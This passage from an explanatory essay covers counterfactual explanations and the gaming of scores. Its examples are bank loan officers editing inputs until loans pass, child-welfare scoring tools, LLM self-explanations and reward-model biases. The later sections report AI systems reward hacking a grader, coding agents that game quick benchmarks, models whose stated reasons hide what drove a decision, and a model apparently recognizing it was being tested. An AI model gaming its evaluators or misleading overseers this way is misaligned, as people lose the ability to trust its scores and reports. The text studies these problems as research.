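Some do, and the most detailed evidence comes from a European bank that decided on consumer loans by score alone. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied all 242,011 applications the bank received between May 2008 and June 2010, handled by 5,634 loan officers at more than 1,000 branches. The officer entered the applicant's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The rating combined an outside credit score, personal details such as age, any history with the bank, and a financial score based on income, costs, assets and liabilities. The system rejected every application rated worse than a cut-off. Officers could not override a rejection or add anything in the applicant's favor, but they could change the entries and ask for a new rating.

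The officers requested 442,255 ratings, an average of 1.83 per application, and one application went through 69 trials. The bank's official systems kept only the last trial for each application. One risk management system stored every trial, but the bank had rarely used it and the officers generally did not know about it, so they had little reason to disguise their earlier attempts.

In January 2009 the bank became worried about the European economy and tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11. It changed nothing else about the ratings or the officers' pay. The table shows the average number of trials for applications that started at each rating.

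| First rating | Trials when the cut-off was 14 | Trials when the cut-off was 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

The number of trials jumped between ratings 14 and 15 under the old rule, and between 11 and 12 under the new one. Officers ran about 30% more trials on applications that failed at first, with customer, loan and officer characteristics held constant. Typing errors should be about as common just above a cut-off as just below it, so a general habit of correcting errors does not explain the jump. Officers could still have been honest if they checked rejected files more carefully than accepted ones.

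### What the officers stood to gain

An officer's bonus could reach 25% of their fixed salary and depended on the volume and terms of the loans they made, but not on whether customers repaid. A better rating raised the fee for a loan slightly, but getting a loan approved at all was worth about 20 times as much as improving its rating by one notch. Managers ranked the officers at least weekly, and they left the sales targets unchanged when the tighter cut-off reduced the number of eligible customers. After the bank granted a loan, another department took it over. The officers therefore had almost no financial stake in repayment, and changing an entry took seconds. Under the condition derived earlier for operators, only their conscience and the risk of discovery could deter them from gaming the inputs.

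That risk was real but varied by input. Officers had to file documents such as a salary certificate with each loan, and the bank later checked a random sample. An officer who inflated an applicant's income needed a matching document, but could understate the applicant's debts by leaving out a debt. When an application failed at first, later trials raised the financial score, while the outside credit score and the account history hardly changed. Officers also ran slightly fewer trials for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account records that officers could not edit.

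Of the roughly 35,000 applications that failed on the first trial, about 16% had passed by the last one. The records do not show how many of the others were too far below the cut-off to pass with altered inputs and how many the officers left alone out of honesty.

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) conclude in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, the published version of the study, that manipulation was widespread among the officers and that low performers did more of it towards the end of the year. They estimate that the incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

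### Five trials in thirteen minutes

The working paper includes the full record of one application, for a loan of €4,000 on May 4, 2009, when the cut-off was 11.

| Time | Liabilities entered | Monthly income entered | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €23,000 | €1,900 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:14 pm | €23,000 | €1,950 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:15:00 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Passes, but the officer rejects it |
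| 4:15:31 pm | €19,000 | €1,950 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:16 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Bank grants the loan |

The officer first entered a slightly higher income, but the application still failed. It passed when the officer cut the liabilities by €13,000, to €10,000. The officer then seems to have had second thoughts and raised them to €19,000, but the application failed again, and less than a minute later the officer changed the figure back to €10,000. Berg and colleagues call this a particularly striking example because the final figure cannot be a correction of an earlier mistake. They chose it for that reason, so it is not typical.

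The officer was in effect running a counterfactual search by hand. The bank did not give its officers counterfactual explanations, and they used trial and error to find the changes that worked. The study shows what professionals may do once they know which change would reverse a decision, but not whether explanations would make them do it more often.

An explanation would at least have shortened the search. It would have given the highest liabilities that still passed, somewhere between €10,000 and €19,000, and the officer could have entered that figure on the second trial. Gaming would then also be harder to spot, because a long series of resubmissions is one of its few visible signs.

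### Correction or gaming?

Some of the officers' edits may have been honest corrections. To tell these from gaming, Berg and colleagues looked at how often the loans defaulted. Suppose an application starts at rating 12 and ends at 11. If the edit corrected a mistake, the loan should default about as often as other loans rated 11. If it was gaming, the loan should default more often, because the customer is still as risky as the first entries indicated.

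In general terms, with Y = 1 for a good outcome, edits have left the score as accurate as before if

P(Y = 1 | edited, final score s) = P(Y = 1 | unedited, final score s)

This resembles König and colleagues' test of whether advice will still work after the model is refitted. A real improvement also passes the test. If a customer pays off a debt and the officer records it, the loan should perform like others with its new rating.

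Berg and colleagues compared loans that took more than two trials with loans that took one or two, because the bank's records do not label loans as edited or unedited. The table gives the share of each group that defaulted within 12 months.

| Period and final rating | One or two trials | More than two trials |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2009, rating 11 | 4.7% | 5.8% (difference not significant) |
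| Before January 2009, rating 14 (the cut-off) | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| After January 2009, rating 10 | 3.9% | 4.3% (difference not significant) |
| After January 2009, rating 11 (the cut-off) | 7.8% | 10.1% |

The gap was significant at the 5% level only at the cut-off, where an edit could turn a rejection into a loan, and it moved when the cut-off moved. Across all loans, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of trials was associated with a 10% to 15% higher default rate, even with customer, loan and officer characteristics held constant. The average default rate was 2.5%, so the increase was about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points.

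Other details suggest gaming. Loans defaulted more often when officers had run the trials in quick succession, which left little time to check anything with the customer. Reductions in liabilities and costs predicted default, but increases in income and assets, which needed documents, did not. A loan's first rating predicted default, while the improvement between the first rating and the last did not.

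The test may understate the gap at the cut-off, because loans with two trials count as the comparison group even though an officer may have edited them once. However, part of the gap could arise without false edits, because each rating covers a range of risk. An officer who stops editing as soon as the application passes will leave it near the bottom of that range, where defaults are more common even if every edit was true. This does not easily explain why hurried edits and missing debts went with more defaults.

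The gap also does not reveal what share of the edits were gaming. Write d_e for the default rate of edited loans, d_u for the rate of unedited loans with the same final rating, and d_0 for the rate that applicants would have had at their original rating. If a share g of the edits were gaming and the rest were corrections, then d_e = g·d_0 + (1 − g)·d_u, which gives

g = (d_e − d_u)/(d_0 − d_u)

After January 2009, the numerator of this fraction was 2.3 percentage points at the cut-off. The denominator is unknown because the bank no longer lent to anyone with a rating of 12. The share of edits that were gaming would be a little over half if those applicants would have defaulted 12% of the time, and about a third if they would have defaulted 15% of the time.

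Edits can fail the outcome test even when all of them are true. If a file omits some of the applicant's income and also one of their debts, an officer who looks only for missing income will correct a real error but make the applicant look safer than they are. Freddie Mac's feedback messages encourage this kind of one-sided search. The outcome test therefore measures whether edits have made the score less accurate, which a lender needs to know, but it doesn't prove that a particular officer lied.

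### A county that kept its model from its workers

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a scoring system on calls to its child abuse hotline since August 2016. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses hundreds of items from county databases to produce a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of outcomes such as the child's placement in foster care within two years. A call screener recommends whether to investigate the family, and a supervisor decides. Unlike the loan officers, these workers can overrule the score. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, and a supervisor who decides against one has to give written reasons.

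Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The county had published documents about the tool online but deliberately told its own workers very little, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers who understood it would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

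The workers investigated the tool themselves by betting on scores before they appeared and discussing the surprising ones. They also computed scores for slightly different versions of the same referral. For example, a worker might run the tool without one family member, then add the person back and run it again. Like the loan officer's five trials, this was a counterfactual search done by hand, but the workers wanted to understand the score.

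Workers learned a good deal about the score, though not all of it was right. Many believed that a report with more people on it gets a higher score. Extra parents and alleged perpetrators do raise the score, but extra children lower it. One supervisor watched a score drop from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change to the inputs. A call screener wanted to be able to take items out of the score and "kinda play with it", and several others asked for an interface for trying out counterfactual inputs. They thought this would help them judge when to trust the tool. Kawakami and colleagues question whether the secrecy achieved its purpose, and found that it left workers distrustful and poorly equipped to use the score.

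The study contains little evidence that workers gamed the tool. It uses saved referral records, so workers could not change much without making the record less complete or less accurate. The type of allegation was one of the few inputs left to their judgment. One worker mentioned not wanting "to go super crazy on allegations" if that would drive the score up unfairly. Choosing a milder category for that reason is literally gaming, but the worker evidently saw it as keeping an unreliable score from going too high. Nobody can say whether the worker was right without knowing what happened to the children. Workers may also be reluctant to describe worse behavior to a researcher at their workplace.

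The workers also earned no bonus for a low or high score, but some believed that administrators were watching how often they overrode the tool, and they sometimes went along with a score against their own judgment. A worker who disagreed could still usually say so openly, whereas the bank's officers could change a decision only by changing the entries. This may be one reason the officers edited so much more, although the bonus is another and the two workplaces differ in many ways.

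### What professionals know that the model does not

A professional who departs from a score may be right to do so. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers some evidence from a fault in the Allegheny tool. Database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of real values, so the tool displayed some incorrect scores. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They could hear the caller's account and look up the correct records themselves.

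*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a longer study with the same main title, repeated the analysis with regressions. When a score was too low, workers still tended to pick out the cases that needed investigating. They were slightly too ready to follow the tool when departing from its recommendation required a supervisor's approval. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) controlled for more details of each case and also found that workers compensated for scores that were too low, but found no evidence that experienced workers did this better than new ones.

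In all three studies, a score is "wrong" if it differs from what the tool would have computed with the right inputs. The researchers did not compare the scores with what later happened to the child. The workers also overrode the tool's output rather than changing its inputs. The studies therefore show that professionals can know enough to correct a model, but not that people who edit inputs use their knowledge to do so.

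*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) measured children's outcomes in a randomized trial in another American county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also consult a risk score from 1 to 20, which they could ignore. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury than children in the control group. The overall rate of investigation did not change, and workers did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that having the score let them pay more attention to things it left out, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances.

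Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, though no group in the trial had decisions made by the algorithm alone. Their measure of harm, hospital admissions, is more convincing than the agency's own records would have been, because the data didn't come from the people making the decisions.

Discretion can also leave a score with little influence. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied about 130,000 observations from a county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, workers could see a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families, made no difference for higher-risk families, and mattered less over time. The model did not use the current allegation,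 the main thing workers had to assess, so they had good reason not to follow the score closely.

These studies give strong reasons to let professionals disagree with a model, but weaker reasons to let them do it by editing the inputs. When a worker overrides a score, the record shows both the model's judgment and the worker's, so somebody can later check which was better. Editing an input combines the two judgments into one score, which looks like the model's assessment of the facts even though it partly reflects the worker's opinion.

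Under the bank's rules, officers could use what they knew about a customer only by changing the inputs. An officer who was sure that a customer was about to pay off a large debt had to enter a smaller debt to act on that knowledge. The entry would be false, but if the officer was right, the loan would perform as well as its new rating predicted. The default rates at the cut-off show that too few edits turned out this way to keep the rating accurate.

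### When gaming helps the person in the file

Operators can also game a score because they care about the person it describes. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) describes research conducted over eight months at a child welfare agency in the American Midwest that served about 1,300 children. Caseworkers there record foster children's needs in a tool called CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths). Their answers also affect foster parents' pay, which rises with the child's mental health needs.

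*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a follow-up study, reports that experienced caseworkers taught new ones how to adjust the CANS entries to produce a higher payment without arousing suspicion. Good foster homes were scarce, and caseworkers feared that a child would have to move if the foster parents did not get enough support. Some foster parents also expected the rate they had received for earlier children. The study calls these adjustments gaming but argues that "repair work" is a better term, since caseworkers were doing extra work to fix a problem the algorithm had created. The evidence comes from interviews and observation, so it does not show how often caseworkers changed the entries.

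These caseworkers had a much larger stake in the result than the loan officers, but that stake did not make them enter more accurate data. Operators with a stake have more reason to enter honest data only if they care about the outcome the score is supposed to measure. The caseworkers cared about keeping the child in a stable home, and a higher needs score helped with that. They may have been right to inflate the score, but the file then exaggerates the child's problems, and a therapist or new caseworker who reads it later may not know that.

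The result of the outcome test here depends on which outcome is measured. The edited files would look worse than others with the same score if the measure were the children's actual needs, but they might look better if it were how long the placements lasted.

Allegheny's workers present a similar difficulty. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose families the county would investigate was 20 percentage points for the tool and 9 for the workers. The tool was better at predicting the outcomes it was trained on: another report to the hotline or a placement in foster care within two years. But the workers were trying to judge whether a child was in danger now, so testing their departures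 from the score against the tool's targets would count some of these judgments as mistakes. The test would also be partly circular, because the county decides which children to place in foster care.

In medicine, an operator can change an input by treating the patient. Since October 2018, a patient's priority for a donor heart in the United States has depended partly on which devices support their circulation. A patient with a balloon pump in the aorta can qualify for the second-highest urgency level. The medical team chooses the treatment, so it can influence the patient's priority. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules, revisited the requirements for these devices in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023).

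*A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing* reports that after the change, deaths on the waiting list among the most urgent patients fell from 139 to 114 per 100 patient-years. The median wait at the highest urgency level fell from 112 days to 39, and transplant rates rose substantially for patients on temporary devices. We would expect these figures if the new rules were getting hearts to the sickest patients sooner. But the death rate in the urgent group would also fall if teams had moved healthier patients into it by giving them devices they could have managed without. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare patients at the same level of urgency who needed the device with those who received it to move up the list, but the record of a balloon pump doesn't show which group a patient belongs to.

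## Can overseers rely on counterfactual explanations of large language models?

A large language model reads text instead of a short table of features, and a text can be changed in too many ways to list. In a 40-word message, replacing one word with any of 10,000 others gives 400,000 possible edits, and replacing two words gives about 78 billion. An explanation presented as the smallest change that alters the model's output is therefore usually the smallest one found among the edits somebody tried.

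Which change counts as smallest also depends on how change is measured. Suppose a factory uses a language model to review maintenance reports, and the model rejects this one: "Replaced the worn bearing on pump 4. Didn't test it, but it should be fine." The model would approve the report if either of two other sentences replaced the second one.

| New second sentence | Single-word changes | Meaning |
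|---|---|---|
| Tested it, and it runs fine. | 5 | Different |
| Testing was not performed; normal operation is expected. | 8 | The same |

A search for the fewest word changes returns the first edit, and a search for the closest meaning returns the second. The second edit changes only the wording, so the reviewer that approves it is responding to a formal tone. The first edit reports something the factory cares about, but typing it does not test the pump. The counterfactual explanation is the same whether the technician runs the pump before changing the report, in which case the edit records an improvement, or only changes the report, which is gaming.

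### How people find the edits

One method is a search in which a program swaps words in the text, for example "terrible" for "great" in a film review, resubmits each version and keeps an edit that changes the model's output. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) is an early paper on such edits.

Researchers also ask a second language model to rewrite the text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instructs a rewriter to remove the jargon from a response, or to make it vaguer. When the rewriter turns a vague response into a precise one, it must keep the length roughly the same, so that a change in the score is less likely to be due to length.

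The easiest method is to ask the model what would have changed its answer. This self-explanation is only a prediction until somebody runs the edited text through the model and sees whether the output changes, which is a normal step in the other methods. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) applied this kind of check and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the data.

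### Asking the model to explain itself

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, designed a test in which they could work out the right answer. The models had to predict income from age and education, house prices from size and numbers of rooms and floors, and heart disease from four facts about a patient. Each of the three data sets contained every combination of the allowed values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases, which the researchers turned into sentences. They collected a model's prediction for every case, so they knew the smallest change that would have altered each prediction.

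They then asked seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, for a counterfactual explanation of each prediction, and tested the answers in a new conversation. In a separate run, they asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction. The table gives the overshoot as a share of the greatest distance between any two cases in the data set.

| Measure | Any counterfactual | Smallest counterfactual |
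|---|---|---|
| Explanations that changed the prediction (income data, average of seven models) | 97% | 36% |
| Average overshoot of o3's successful explanations, by data set | 16–50% | 1–2% |
| Explanations that gave the smallest change that works (average of all models and data sets) | 3% | 15% |

When the models were not told to keep the change small, they often suggested extreme ones. When o3 was asked what would put a house above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such answers are correct, but an overseer would learn almost nothing from them about what decided the case. When asked for the smallest change, the models mostly suggested one that was too small to change the decision. An overseer who believed them would think a decision was closer to changing than it was.

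Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple causes. They reworded the income question 50 times for one model, and 91% of its failed explanations failed under every wording. Difficulty measuring distance does not explain the failures either, since o3 picked the nearest of four cases correctly in all 1,000 trials. In 30 written reasoning traces from another model, they found no sign that the model explicitly tried to predict its own answers. Instructing it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

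Later work on film reviews and sentence pairs found higher success rates. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten openly available models from two older families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. On film reviews, the smallest models in the two families succeeded in changing their own verdicts 4% and 12% of the time, and the largest did so 89% and 87% of the time. Across both tasks, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

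These results are consistent with the earlier study, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how far each edit was from the original text, not how far it went beyond the smallest edit that would have changed the verdict. In their example, a model rewrites a review that calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging to call it engaging, enjoyable and surprising. The edit changes the verdict from negative to positive, but it does not show which criticism mattered because it replaces all of them.

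In another test, the models had to list the words behind a verdict and then change only those words. Their edits usually became smaller and closer to the words that human readers had marked as important, but did not change the verdict more reliably. An explanation can therefore look more convincing to an overseer without describing the model any better.

### Newer models and ordinary explanations

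There is better news about ordinary explanations, in which a model simply gives its reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Other language models had to predict how each model would answer a slightly different question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

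(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% gains 6 of a possible 20 points, so it scores 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations were slightly more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

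But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when the alternative was to swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. An overseer who relied on the stated principle would have missed that gender affected the decision.

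One of the two 2026 studies tested older models on counterfactual explanations, and the other tested newer models on ordinary explanations. So neither shows whether the newest models can find the smallest change that would alter their own decisions.

Randomness complicates every test of this kind. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single run is weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer approves a borderline report 30% of the time, whatever its wording. A technician who tries five cosmetic edits has an 83% chance of getting at least one approved, and may conclude that the new wording caused the approval. However, randomness does not explain most of the failures. For one model in the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, randomness would have limited the score to at most 78%, but the actual score was 36%.

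### Edits that expose a poor indicator

Edits are more useful when someone has tested them on the model. If an edit changes only the wording and reliably reverses the verdict, the overseer learns that the model relies on a poor indicator, whatever reasons the model gives.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such indicators in seven language models that decided on loans, job interviews and university admissions. They had a language model suggest features that might affect the decisions and write two versions of each application that differed in one such feature. Across up to 2,500 invented loan applications, a more formal tone raised the approval rate by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points in two versions of Google's Gemma 3. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications, it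 treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and judged that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other.

The models' written reasoning would not have revealed these effects. Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion as a reason in only 12% of the responses where the decision changed. The effects are also small, so one reversed decision would prove little. Arcuschin and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of pairs to establish them. Edits that change only one feature are also hard to write. A quality check removed 42% of the candidate features because the edits risked changing something else.

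Other researchers have used edits to examine reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, had GPT-4o edit pairs of responses, making the preferred one worse and the other better in 15 respects, such as clarity, correctness and harmlessness. They then checked which edits reversed the reward model's preference.

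In one pair, a reward model rightly preferred a response that declined to help with betting on dog fights. But it scored that response even higher after one edit made it disrespectful to the user and after another added false information. In another pair, two reward models both preferred a response that protected someone's private information. The first model changed its preference when edits made the response less assertive or less relevant, among other changes. The second did so only when the response became less sensitive or less informative. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for the same preference, which an overseer could not have learned from the models' preferences alone.

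These were small models, but stronger ones have similar faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that on questions about politics, Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open model, gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. The researchers found this because a typing error in one sampled response led their search to try variations in spacing.

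The same reward model also gave higher scores to responses with invented facts. When users asked about events that never happened, adding specific false details to the response raised its score by 2.5 points on average, although a language model standing in for a human judge chose the false version in only 16% of pairs. The false details make the substance of the response worse, so checking only for superficial changes in wording would have missed this fault.

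In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested each explanation in two ways. Adding the named behavior to the lower-scoring response had to raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one had to lower its score. On one reward model, 36% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests. Even after He and colleagues trained a smaller model on the results of such tests, only 48% of its explanations passed.

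The explanations that passed pointed to six superficial habits, such as padding an answer or writing that a user "should" rather than "can" expect a result. He and colleagues then wrote these habits into poor responses and retrained the reward models to reject them. On a test of resistance to superficial features, one model's score rose from 70% to 79%. Retraining it on the same amount of ordinary data raised the score to 76%, so the targeted edits accounted for only about a third of the gain.

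An overseer who discovers that a model favors formally worded loan applications can report the fault, but a loan officer can exploit it by writing more formally. This is easier than editing an income figure and does not require a false statement.

### When explanations mislead

The owner of a model can also make its explanations look good. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with models that read tables. Many explanation programs start from a person's features and change them step by step until the model accepts the person, and a slightly different starting point can lead to a different answer. Slack and colleagues trained models under which men and women seemed to need similar changes to be accepted. After a tiny adjustment to the men's data, such as changing their age by half a year, the same program found much easier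 changes for them. On loan and crime data, the adjustment made the changes 2 to 20 times easier for the favored group, and the models lost no accuracy.

That attack exploits a step-by-step search through numbers, so it does not directly apply to methods that use a second model to rewrite the text. Slack and colleagues also found that explanations were more robust when the search started from random points, when it could change fewer features, and when the models were simpler. A language model might also give misleading explanations itself. The 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear incentive to do this, and left open how well the results apply to a model that tries to hide its reasoning. The researchers also saw occasional signs that a model recognized it was being tested.

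### Who chooses the explanation

An overseer can be misled even when every explanation is true, because somebody has to choose which ones to show. In the dog-fight example, three edits to the preferred response and five to the other each reversed the reward model's preference. One edit to the preferred response encouraged more discussion of dog fights, and an overseer who saw only that edit would think that the reward model guards against harm. An overseer would think the opposite after seeing only the edit that gave the other response advice on how to identify winning dogs.

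The choice of explanation also affects what people do next. If the factory's software shows the technician the edit about testing, the technician may test the pump or falsely claim to have tested it. If it shows the formal sentence, the technician has no reason to test it. In Upadhyay and colleagues' experiment, most counselors followed the one counterfactual explanation they saw, even when another plan was faster. Whoever selects the explanation can use this influence well, as the bank does in Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's model when it recommends the changes most likely to lead to repayment. But a software supplier that earns more when more files pass has a reason to select the easiest edit.

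Selection also happens without any such motive. Jiang and colleagues tested only the 15 attributes on their list, and Arcuschin and colleagues could find only the features that a language model suggested. Wang and colleagues discouraged their program from proposing anything that required major changes to a response. Rerunning an edit confirms that it works but does not reveal the edits left out. Overseers have to write and test their own edits to find those, which is also how the bank's loan officers found the entries that got a loan approved.

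## What happens when developers adjust an AI system to satisfy its evaluator?

The developer of an AI system is in much the same position as the loan officer. The score is the result from an evaluator, which may be a test, a grading model or a monitor that looks for bad behavior. The outcome is good behavior when people use the system. The developer is the operator, because they can find out why a version failed and then change its training, its prompt or the test.

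Suppose a grader fails a coding assistant for apparently telling a user that a program worked without running it. The developer learns that the answer would have passed if it had included the program's output. Training the assistant to run programs before reporting on them would improve it. If the developer instead rewarded it for including anything that looks like output, it might game the test by passing without running the program. The developer might also discover that the assistant had run the program and the grader had missed it, in which case changing the grader would be a correction.

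Adjusting an AI system to satisfy its evaluator is only loosely comparable to editing a loan record. A loan officer who edits a record doesn't change the borrower, whereas a developer changes the system itself, including its behavior on the test. Whether this is gaming depends on how the system behaves elsewhere. Also, in most of the evidence nobody follows a counterfactual explanation. A training process generates many answers, an evaluator scores them, and the process makes the high-scoring kinds more common. Such studies can show whether pressure to raise a score improves the score without a matching improvement in the outcome, but not whether explanations lead people to apply that pressure.

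### Picking the best of many versions

With public rankings, people do make the choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores gives the estimated chance that one beats the other. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests between 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many versions privately and then published the score of only one. In March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private versions on the main ranking and another 16 on the ranking for models that read images.

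A developer can have several versions of a model scored and use the best result, much as the loan officers reran a rating until it passed. Each score includes some luck, so the highest of several will on average be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

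LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two scores for the identical model are within each other's margin of error, roughly 20 points either way. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because picking the highest-scoring of several versions exploits this kind of random error.

The operators have a better case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report in one passage that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena points out that these numbers depend on how much the simulated scores vary, an amount the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

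Suppose the true scores of 27 versions of an AI system vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and voting adds random error with the same standard deviation. On average, the top version will score about 28 points above the mean. About 14 of those points reflect a real difference, and the other 14 are luck that will disappear with enough new votes. If all 27 versions were identical, the top one would still initially score about 20 points above the mean by luck.

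The 14 points that remain measure how much the Arena's voters like the answers. LMArena argues that any sizable gain must come from a substantially better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. In arguing this, LMArena treats the votes as the outcome. If voters are drawn to confident or flattering answers, new votes will confirm the winner's lead even though the model is no more useful, because collecting more votes corrects for luck but not for a mistaken preference.

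Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Even if it does, the training is partly an improvement, because the model gets better at the questions people ask on the site. But anyone who treated the score as a measure of general ability would overestimate the gain.

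Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the ranking and several of the critics work for Cohere, whose models appear in it. LMArena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison objected that a company can still use the scores to choose which model to release and keep the others unpublished. In a longer reply, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release, but only if the company had tested more than 10 versions at once.

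Readers of a ranking cannot correct for selection if they don't know how many versions a developer tried or how similar the versions were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how much this could matter. Similar versions tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so trying another one adds less chance of a lucky score than an independent try would. Under their assumptions, 27 related versions count as between 5 and 19 independent tries. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a lead over another model has to be 1.64 standard errors with one try, but about 2.3 to 2.8 with 5 to 19 independent tries.

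Many published leads are too small to be statistically significant, however many versions the developer tried. Yang and Chen examined 394 gaps between neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed tests instead of votes. Only three gaps were significant, even assuming each developer had tried a single version. One of those three was no longer significant if the developer had privately tried three or more.

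### Revising an answer to please a grader

A developer can also have a grading model explain what is wrong with an answer and have another model revise it. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. The same model played both author and judge. The judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote the essay. The researchers repeated this five times, starting from 23 essays by real applicants. Three people then graded each version by the judge's criteria, and no grader saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

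With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose while the human scores leveled off and then fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. When GPT-3.5 graded the same essays without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so GPT-3.5 being a poor judge does not by itself explain the gap.

The gap appeared when the author and the judge could see the same number of earlier rounds. When one saw more than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that shared context leads both to misread the criteria in the same way. A separate evaluator therefore offers less protection if it uses the same model and information as the system it evaluates.

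This experiment is the closest in this area to a test of the whole argument about explanations. The judge explained how to get a better score, the author followed that advice, and people measured the quality of the result. But the author was a program, and nobody checked whether each suggested change would have raised the score by itself, as it should if the advice is a counterfactual explanation.

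Later work found the same pattern in programming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study of AI agents that repeatedly ran and revised code to improve a quick measure of its performance. The researchers then evaluated the code under more realistic conditions. On Kernel-Bench, which involves code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimizations improved the quick measure without improving performance on the real task. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm design problems, 46.8% did. Running code helps to check it only if the test conditions resemble real use, so programming may be harder to check than is often assumed.

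### Training pressure on written reasoning

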